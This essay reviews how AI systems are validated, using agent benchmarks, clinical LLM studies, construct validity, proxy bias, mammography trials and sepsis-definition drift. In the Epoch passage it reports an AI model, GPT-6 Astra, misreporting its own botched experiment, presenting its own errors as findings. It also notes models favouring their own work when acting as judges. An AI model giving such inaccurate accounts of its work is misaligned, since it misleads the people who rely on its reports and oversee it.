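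Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, apply a similar idea in drug development to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over several steps, often using other software. Before testing, the organisation writes down who will use the agent, which decisions it will influence, which data it may use, what it must not do and when it must hand over to a person. Testers then examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer. For example, an agent that ranks hospitals as clinical trial sites might read the trial's requirements and past recruitment figures correctly but lose the information on current capacity between two steps, producing a plausible but misleading ranking.

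Burugupalli and colleagues base the risk on what the agent could do if a control failed, which may be more than its official task allows. This usefully adds to the legal idea of purpose, because a statement of purpose would not cover the risk from an agent that is only supposed to recommend sites but has a password that lets it change patients' records. The researchers based their framework partly on interviews with 18 specialists from drug companies, research services and computing firms. The roles they list do not include patients or trial participants.

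### When the client is the judge

Outside medicine, the person who pays for the work often decides whether it is good enough. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this idea, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional produced. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

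Three evaluators compared the AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. A project counted as a success if most of them considered the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work, particularly design work, could satisfy a rubric and still fall below professional standards.

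*Remote Labor Index* (2025) reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But the best agent then succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators could recognise acceptable work. Agreement will be more informative now that more projects pass. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

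Whether 41% is good enough depends on what failures cost the client, much as the choice between systems A and B depends on t. The median project cost $200, and evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge one. If the client's time is worth $60 an hour, each check costs about $11. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, trying it first pays off if it succeeds more than about 6% of the time (11/200). For this client, 2.5% was therefore too low, while 41% is well above the threshold.

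The calculation assumes that the client recognises every failure. The evaluators had a professional's version to compare against, which a client would not have. Suppose that the client misses one failure in five, and each missed failure costs $1,000 more than the AI saved. At a 41% success rate, the client saves about $83 per project on average, but spends $11 on checking and loses $117 to unnoticed failures, and so loses money overall. Clients can probably tell whether a logo is any good by looking at it, but they may not find out for years whether structural drawings are sound.

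The evaluators in the Remote Labor Index stood in for the clients. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, was its own client when it tested models on tasks its staff do regularly. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

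For Epoch, however, 65% was a failure. Hong and colleagues say that every one of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader unfamiliar with such experiments might have believed it.

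The October result is slightly too harsh, because Epoch had removed a basic charting task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that they will fail all the remaining ones.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did meet the standard Epoch sets for contractors when they analysed a data centre, so the same work would have been good enough from a contractor but not from an employee. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they would have been poor substitutes for the client in judging work.

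These results support the argument in *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) that general benchmarks cannot establish whether an agent suits a particular organisation. Neither the model's training nor a public test will have covered the organisation's own data, aims and constraints. Errors can also build up over several steps. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each of four steps completes all four correctly only 66% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but on Epoch's own work Fable averaged about 82% and Astra 65%.

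Benthall and Clark, who work at the AI governance company Monitaur, want the end users to validate the agent, along with the "principal stakeholders", those it is meant to benefit most. The two groups may differ, and the agent may also affect people who are in neither. Suppose a hospital buys an agent that fills cancelled appointments by phoning patients and offering the slot to whoever answers first. The managers see fewer empty slots and the receptionists have less to do, so both approve. Deaf patients and people who can't answer the phone at work wait longer, and nobody has asked them. Benthall and Clark's procedure begins by listing all stakeholders and their goals, but it defines success by the principals' goals.

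### Experts or the people affected

Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, argue that experts in the field should decide what counts as correct, and that the technical team should not be able to overrule them. In their scheme, the experts set the standards, help write the tests and keep checking the system in use. In their example, an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation finds the right documents and writes fluent answers, but specialists notice that it leaves out caveats and oversimplifies the rules. Customers who don't know the caveats would be unlikely to notice that they are missing. Gren and Dobslaw draw on their experience with such projects and do not measure whether expert control improves the results.

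Knowing how often a system errs does not give anyone special authority over how much each error matters. A radiologist can estimate that system A will cause nine extra false alarms for each extra case it finds, but the people who would have the biopsies should decide whether that is worth it. A doctor may also fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer more than a complaint about an unnecessary test, and so prefer a lower threshold t than the patient does. Specialists in the same field also disagree with each other, so deferring to experts often means choosing which one to follow.

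The people affected can also point out what the experts forgot to test. Gren and Dobslaw give the example of employees who ask a personnel system how holiday and parental leave interact, a question the original tests might not cover. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, found a larger gap in 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks relevant to people who track their own health. The tasks mostly involved analysing data that had already been collected. A person with migraines first has to decide whether to record sleep, meals or something else, and then keep recording it, but the benchmarks largely omitted both problems.

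But people who would live with the errors may not know enough about them to choose well. Someone who has never had a biopsy may think it trivial or terrifying. Patients who volunteer for a committee may be healthier, better educated or angrier than the rest, and they can't speak for patients who differ from them. Asking them also doesn't always reveal more than research would. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found the gaps in the benchmarks by comparing them with existing studies of self-tracking, without asking people to vote on them.

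Dividing the work between experts and the people affected resolves most of these objections. Experts estimate the true and false positives and explain what each one involves, and the people affected then choose t. If a system gives a probability of disease, each patient can apply a personal threshold, whereas a system that outputs only yes or no applies the same threshold to everyone. But when scanners are scarce, a cautious patient's scan delays someone else's, so the hospital has to set a common threshold and should publish it.

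The division fails when the two groups disagree about what counts as a case. Some small tumours grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. A pathologist may count finding one as a true positive, while a patient who had an operation for it may consider it a false alarm. Moving one such patient from TP to FP changes the system's net benefit even if t stays the same.

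## When expert approval and real outcomes part

Experts, clients and users can all approve of a system that helps nobody. To find out whether approval predicts a benefit, researchers have to measure the same advice in more than one way and compare the results. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026).

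A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it, so every patient had one plan from before the advice and one from after it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and gave the actual treatment. Nobody acted on the health workers' plans, which protected the patients, but the study therefore can't show whether the advice would have made anyone healthier.

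Abaluck and colleagues compared the plans in four ways. The on-site physicians rated both plans for patients they had treated, without knowing which plan the model had influenced. The researchers checked how closely the diagnoses and prescriptions in each plan matched those in the physician's own plan. A laboratory tested patients with suitable symptoms for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even if nobody had ordered a test. Three academic physicians in the same city reviewed the records of 59 patients, none of whom they had met.

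### What the on-site physicians saw

After 95% of visits, the 21 health workers said the model's advice had helped them give better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. They reported an error by the model after only 0.5% of visits, though more than half of the workers later agreed that its advice had contained errors. Reporting an error required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them.

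The on-site physicians were much less impressed. The table covers about 450 patients and excludes earlier ones, because a software fault had always shown the unassisted plan first.

| On-site physicians' rating | Before the advice | Change after it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | 64.2% | −0.9 points | No |
| Plan could cause short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 points | No |
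| A medication is missing | 38.3% | −2.5 points | Yes |
| Care instructions are missing | 41.1% | −2.2 points | Yes |
| Useless tests per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 | Yes |

Almost two thirds of the original plans contained errors, so the model had plenty to correct. But the physicians considered the two plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, and for the rest they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often. When they guessed which plan the model had influenced, they were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. They rated a plan more favorably when they believed the model had helped with it, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

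The health workers' plans hardly came closer to the physicians' own, either. Before the advice, 66% of the plans lacked a medication the physician had prescribed, and 73% lacked a diagnosis the physician had made. After the advice, these shares were only 1.4 and 0.2 percentage points lower, and neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The advice itself partly explains this. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. GPT-5 classified 53% of them as moving the plan closer to the physician's and 35% as moving it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed moved the plan closer. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones, even though they had the patient in front of them.

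### Why the academic reviewers disagreed

The academic physicians gave a much more favourable verdict. For the same 59 patients, the two groups' ratings changed as follows.

| | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error, before the advice | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the advice | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Change in plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
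| Change in plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Lead of the assisted plan when asked which does less harm | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

The changes in the academic reviewers' ratings were all statistically significant, while none of the changes in the on-site physicians' ratings were. With 59 patients, some of the differences between the columns could be chance, but the last difference is 33 points, more than twice its standard error if the two groups' ratings are treated as independent. The choice of patients probably doesn't explain it either. Abaluck and colleagues picked patients whose original plan the on-site physician had rated very harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings. Choosing plans for their bad ratings should, if anything, have made the revised plans look better to the on-site physicians, because some of those bad ratings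 would have been flukes.

A reviewer who sees only a patient's record can check a plan against it, but can't check whether the record describes the patient accurately and fully. Suppose a health worker notes that a patient has high blood pressure, but not that she stopped taking her tablets because she couldn't afford them. If the model recommends a stronger drug, a reviewer who reads the same note may well agree, while a physician who has talked to her would know that she won't buy that drug either.

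In Kano, though, the academic reviewers had the physician's notes and the test results as well as the health worker's account. They lacked only what the physician had noticed and not written down. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information affected the model's recommendations by giving it the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its recommendations about laboratory tests improved. Those that agreed with the physician's choices rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that went against them fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its recommendations about prescriptions barely changed, and it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

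The two groups may also have had different priorities. When Abaluck and colleagues read through the cases, most of the disagreement seemed to involve patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic reviewers saw more value in the extra care the model recommended. The model's instructions described high blood pressure as "a low priority" unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but in the one example the paper prints, the model first advises rechecking a reading of 163/107 in a patient with a painful leg joint. An academic may think of the stroke this patient could have in ten years, while a clinic physician may think that she came about her leg and is unlikely to return. Neither has made a factual mistake, so more access to the patient might not resolve their disagreement.

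### What the laboratory added

The laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The table shows how many tests each plan included and, in brackets, how many of those were for patients who had the condition. It counts patients without relevant symptoms as negative and leaves out those with missing results.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Tests before the advice | Tests after the advice | Tests ordered by the on-site physician |
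|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 of 575 | 313 (13) | 290 (12) | 138 (9) |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 of 354 | 27 (2) | 41 (3) | 14 (3) |
| Anaemia | 49 of 449 | 41 (4) | 65 (5) | 20 (4) |

The advice led health workers to drop 23 malaria tests, 22 of which would have been negative. In the other case, the model had said to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker mistakenly deleted the test and kept the drug. For the other two conditions, 38 extra tests found two extra cases. Only one of the 24 extra anaemia tests was positive, although 11% of all patients had anaemia, so the model seems to have been no better than chance at choosing whom to test. But one case is very little to go on, and a cheap test can be worthwhile even if it is usually negative. About 7% of treatment decisions for the three conditions together didn't match the patient's condition,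 and this share did not change significantly.

These results also count against the on-site physicians. They ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia, so a plan could have matched theirs exactly and still missed the other 45. A researcher who measured quality by closeness to the physicians' plans would have marked down any advice to test those 45.

But the laboratory tests covered only three conditions and did not include high blood pressure, which the two groups of physicians disagreed about most. Settling that disagreement would require following patients for years and counting their strokes. The tests also don't show whether treating all 49 patients for anaemia would have made them feel better.

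### People using the models on their own

Many people consult a chatbot without involving a health worker. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and terrible headache. Participants were asked to imagine being the patient, name the conditions they were considering, and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had supplied lists of relevant conditions.

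In the 2024 experiment, some participants could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. When the researchers gave the medical scenarios directly to the models, their answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. People without the models had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 47%.

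The fall from 95% to 34% somewhat exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so longer answers had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, where everyone had to give a single answer. The models alone scored 56.3%, while participants scored about 43% with or without a model, so the models still gave no measurable help.

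Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find the cause. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of them, less often than when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations they read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and it came up later in only seven of those. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleeding brain artery to GPT-4o in very similar words. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

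Participants also could hardly tell the models' good suggestions from the bad, as in Kano. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 39% were correct.

Medical exam questions and simulated patients, two common substitutes for testing with people, would not have revealed these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

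The participants were paid £2.25 to relay somebody else's symptoms, whereas a person in pain may describe it more fully or may panic. Today's models are also far more capable and may ask better questions. For both reasons, the 34% is a poor estimate of how well people would do now, but a high exam score is not evidence that the problem has gone away.

### Dividing up the gap

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) tries to estimate how much each difference between the test and real use contributed to the fall. It starts with the models' 95% accuracy and changes one thing at a time. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the query instead of doctors, and to 64% when the single query became a conversation. The paper attributes the remaining fall, from 64% to 34%, to what users did with the answers.

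They conclude that better tests could address about half of the gap, because testers can collect patients' queries and conversations. The other half depends on people's decisions, which testers can learn about only by studying people.

This split is approximate, as Raman and colleagues say, because it depends on the order of the steps. If each step preserves a fixed share of the correct answers (conversation, for instance, preserves 64/83, or 77%), reversing the order gives a very different split with the same start and end.

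| Change | Points lost, in the published order | Points lost, in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Patients write the query | 12 | 5 |
| The query becomes a conversation | 19 | 12 |
| Users decide what to answer | 30 | 45 |

Reversing the order raises the share of the gap attributed to users' decisions from half to nearly three quarters. Neither order is the correct one, since a mistake often has two causes. If a patient leaves out a symptom and then ignores a vague answer, one can blame either step.

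The figures for the steps are also uncertain. Raman and colleagues' 64% is lower than the 66 to 73% that Bean and colleagues reported for the three models. Using the average of the three, about 69%, would shift five percentage points from the conversation to the users. The figure for the last step is the remainder, so it includes anything that nobody measured separately, such as the advantage of longer answers. The split is good evidence that all three steps matter, but not of how much each one matters.

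Raman and colleagues suggest that test makers publish a card stating each test's assumptions, for example that doctors wrote the queries and that the model's answer is the final decision. A hospital could then check which assumptions hold for its own patients, starting with those that are easiest to check. That seems sensible, though nobody has yet tested whether such cards lead to better decisions.

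### Construct validity

Exam questions may be a good test of medical knowledge even if they don't predict how well people do with a chatbot. The score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces the idea to psychology, where researchers needed it for personality traits and other qualities that can't be observed directly.

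| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks cover every important part of the quality | A test of medical advice that hardly mentions long-term illness would fail |
| Predictive | Whether scores predict later performance | Exam scores did not predict how people did with the models |
| Convergent | Whether different tests of the same quality agree | In Kano, the two groups of physicians hardly agreed on which plans could cause short-term harm (kappa below 0.06) |
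| Discriminant | Whether the test can be told apart from tests of other qualities | A test of bias that ranks models as tests of reasoning do would fail |

Andrew Bean also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed how well 445 language model tests from leading conferences meet such standards. Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are rough because the reviewers' judgements were only moderately consistent, with an average kappa of 0.52 on papers that two of them had read.

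Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of the same safety quality often ranked the models quite differently, while tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as closely as tests of the same ability did. One well-known measure of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, correlated more closely with the reasoning tests than with the other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ-accuracy score by improving its reasoning, without making it any fairer. Low agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, because two tests may cover different parts of a broad quality such as safety, but it does mean that a buyer can't rely on a test's label to know what it measures.

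Content validity is easier to check because it only requires reading the questions. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 questions like those the public asks, taken from six health tests including HealthBench. They compared the results with the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office.

| Subject | Share of test questions | Share of visits to doctors' offices |
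|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 24% | 24% |
| Managing long-term illness | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |

Suppose a system gives good answers to 60% of questions about long-term illness and 90% of all others. It would score 88% on a test with the first mix and 78% on one with the second. Some high-risk subjects are also almost absent. Only 73 questions involved suicidal thoughts, and nine of those came from the tests in the newest group, which includes conversations with a chatbot.

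Visits to doctors aren't an ideal yardstick, though. People may well ask a chatbot about a new rash but see their doctor about their diabetes, so a good test of chatbots need not cover the same mix of subjects as those visits. The finding that only 4.6% of questions concerned older people is also uncertain, because it is based only on questions that gave some clue to the person's age. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that these tests can't show how well models handle the missing subjects, not that models handle them badly.

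### When cost stands in for need

A test can use data from real patients and still measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a program that American health systems used to find the patients with the greatest health needs, so they could give them extra help such as more time with nurses. Need is hard to measure, so the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that care costs more for sicker people.

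In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues showed that ranking patients by predicted cost put Black patients at a disadvantage. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one's care costs $9,000 a year and the other's costs $7,200 because she can't take time off for appointments. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the second may need the help more.

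Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, the Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than the white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Checking the program against its reference standard would not have revealed the problem, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The cost records were accurate, but cost was the wrong quantity to use. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a second measure of need, the number of chronic illnesses. This count is also a proxy, since it treats mild asthma and advanced kidney disease alike and misses undiagnosed illnesses, but its faults are different from those of cost.

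### Whether outcomes settle the matter

If judgements and proxies can both mislead, the obvious remedy is to use the system on some patients but not others and compare their outcomes. Researchers in Sweden did this with AI for breast screening, randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, a program assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

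The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Radiologists may have missed these tumours, or the tumours may have grown quickly. The published rates imply roughly these numbers of cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
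| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity of screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so detecting the additional cancers did not increase the rate of false alarms. According to Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, the program also reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. These results are much better evidence than any panel's opinion of the program.

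The main outcome is still uncertain. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 70 fewer to 28 more per 100,000 women. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) nevertheless reported the difference as a reduction achieved by the AI.

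Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show only that AI was not much worse, and decided beforehand that a rate up to 20% higher would be acceptable. The upper limit of 18% just meets that condition. If they had chosen 15%, the same data would have failed. How much worse a screening programme may be in return for saving radiologists' time is a judgement about costs and harms that data on cancers cannot settle.

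To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as the existing trial had. Even that trial took nearly five years to produce results on interval cancers, from the first enrolment in April 2021 to publication in January 2026. An interim analysis of about 80,000 women came out earlier, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the analysis covered how many cancers screening found, not how many it missed.

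### Cancers that would never have mattered

The table shows that doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. AI presumably helped doctors find some of the extra tumours early, which may save lives. Without AI, those tumours would have come to light after the trial's follow-up ended. Others may grow too slowly ever to do harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the detection of such tumours overdiagnosis.

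Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, because each counts as a cancer that screening found. The AI group's sensitivity would be 77%, not 80.5%, if its 82 interval cancers were divided by the other group's total of 355 cancers. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from diagnosing more cancers rather than missing fewer. Topol reports that detection rose by 29% for all cancers but 24% for invasive ones, so it must have risen by more than 29% for non-invasive growths, which are more likely to be harmless.

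Nobody can tell which women were overdiagnosed, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can see what it would have done. Researchers therefore estimate the number from whole populations, and their estimates differ widely. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* describes a study of more than 57,000 British women that estimated the figure at 3.7% of the cancers found by screening. In AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*, a researcher named Ryser, whose own estimate was also lower than earlier ones, argues that those were inflated.

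At 3.7%, about 13 of the 338 women whose cancers were found by screening with AI would have been overdiagnosed. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, the figure would be at least 19%. The British estimate doesn't rule this out, because it describes ordinary screening and the tumours that only AI finds may be different. Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were harmless. Women screened with AI should have fewer cancers in the following years than women screened without it if AI mostly finds dangerous tumours early, and about as many if it mostly finds harmless ones.

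Deaths from breast cancer seem a more decisive outcome than interval cancers, which are only a proxy for the harm screening is meant to prevent. But deaths are rarer and come later, so a study of them would need even more women and many more years. Even if deaths did fall, someone would still have to decide how many unnecessary operations were acceptable for each life saved.

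## When the wanted behaviour changes

The Swedish screening trial took nearly five years to report on interval cancers. A hospital that buys a screening program now may receive a newer version, use it on different women and follow different guidelines. The results still hold for the program, women and guidelines in the trial, but somebody has to judge whether they apply to the hospital's own use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated.

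### Four kinds of change

Let x be a case, such as a patient's record, and y the right answer for it. P(x) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is to be right for a given case. A validation can stop being reliable when P(x) changes, P(y|x) changes, people redefine the right answer, or someone updates the system. "Drift" here means any of the first three of these changes. Some papers, including *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, use "model drift" for the resulting loss of performance.

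An imaginary program recommends antibiotics for urinary infections. P(x) changes if the hospital opens a kidney unit and sees more patients with complicated infections. P(y|x) changes if bacteria become resistant and a drug no longer cures the kind of patient it used to cure. The definition changes if a new guideline calls for shorter courses and testers start to count longer ones as wrong. The table shows how each change could affect the program's accuracy in 1,000 patients if the program keeps giving the same answer to the same patient.

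| What changed | Simple infections (share right) | Complicated infections (share right) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 (95%) | 200 (70%) | 90% |
| More complicated infections | 500 (95%) | 500 (70%) | 82.5% |
| Resistance to a common drug | 800 (85%) | 200 (70%) | 82% |
| Shorter courses in the guideline | 800 (80%) | 200 (70%) | 78% |

An update changes the system's answers, and stable overall accuracy can hide the change. If a new version is right for 90% of patients with each kind of infection, overall accuracy is still 90%, but 40 more patients with simple infections get a wrong answer than before.

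Knowing which change has happened helps testers, because some take much less work to deal with than others. If only the mix of cases has changed, testers can recalculate the accuracy from their old results (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%), provided they recorded the groups that matter. After a change of definition, they can have experts mark the old cases again, and after an update, they can run the new version on the old cases. When resistance changes, testers need new patients, because the old records show only which drugs worked at the time.

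The reversal of the advice on peanuts doesn't quite fit any of the four, because only the experts' knowledge changed. For a tester, this is like a change of definition because someone has to correct the recorded answers, but it also means the earlier scores were wrong when people relied on them.

A change in the mix of cases may reduce a system's performance only slightly. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a program that predicts which patients will die after surgery. Its developers trained it on inpatients and outpatients. When they tested it on inpatients only, its performance fell by a modest but statistically significant amount.

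Changes can also come suddenly. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a program that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate patients' risks. The study found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 and treated the start of the pandemic separately, as a period of sudden drift. A yearly check would have found little drift in the first three years and could then have missed the sudden drift for months.

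### Sepsis under successive definitions

No single test confirms sepsis, so expert committees define it by lists of criteria, which they have revised several times. The 1991 definition required an infection and at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. A 2001 revision added further signs and laboratory results. The 2016 definition, known as Sepsis-3, dropped the four signs and requires evidence that organs are failing. That evidence is a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a scale that grades six organ systems. In October 2025 researchers published an updated scale, SOFA-2.

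Qin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, applied these criteria to the same 516 patients with suspected infections at a hospital in Chongqing. Of these patients, 319 had sepsis by the 1991 criteria, 269 by SOFA, and 249 by SOFA-2. A program that reproduced the 1991 criteria perfectly would therefore diagnose sepsis in 70 more patients than one that followed SOFA-2.

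| Definition used for scoring | Patients with sepsis | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 319 | 319 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2016 | 269 | 232 | 37 | 87 | 76% |

The program loses 24 points although neither it nor any patient has changed. The newer definition seems to pick out the patients in danger more precisely, since 44 of the 269 patients who meet it died within 28 days, compared with 45 of the 319 who meet the older one. A program that reproduced the SOFA criteria would lose much less under SOFA-2, because the two sets of criteria classify only 20 of the 516 patients differently.

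Old scores can't be corrected for a new definition by a fixed amount, because the effect depends on the hospital. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scales in 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infections in the United States and the Netherlands. SOFA-2 raised the share with sepsis from 48.7% to 52.0% in this group, whereas it lowered the number in Chongqing. About 10% of the US and Dutch patients had sepsis by only one of the scales, mainly because SOFA-2 measures breathing and kidney function differently.

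The death rates don't show which scale is right about the patients on whom SOFA-2 and the old scale disagree. Of those with sepsis only by SOFA-2, 9.2% died in intensive care, compared with 8.3% of those with sepsis only by the old scale and 6.7% of patients with sepsis by neither. Zhu and colleagues advise using both scales until experts agree on new criteria.

Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) report in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that small differences in how researchers apply the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis markedly affect how well programs appear to predict the condition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* scored one program against several definitions. The program did well on Sepsis-3, which its developers had used to train it, and less well on the others.

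Old criteria can also stay useful for another purpose. According to NEJM Clinician, the 2026 international sepsis guidelines favour the four signs from 1991 over a short version of SOFA for screening, because the short version misses more cases. A program that reproduced the 1991 criteria might therefore be acceptable for choosing whom to examine, but not for diagnosing sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

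Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis prediction program made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. The program recalculates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the program's first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

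Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the program missed 1,709 of these (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It raised an alert in only 183 sepsis stays where the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors learned little from it.

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

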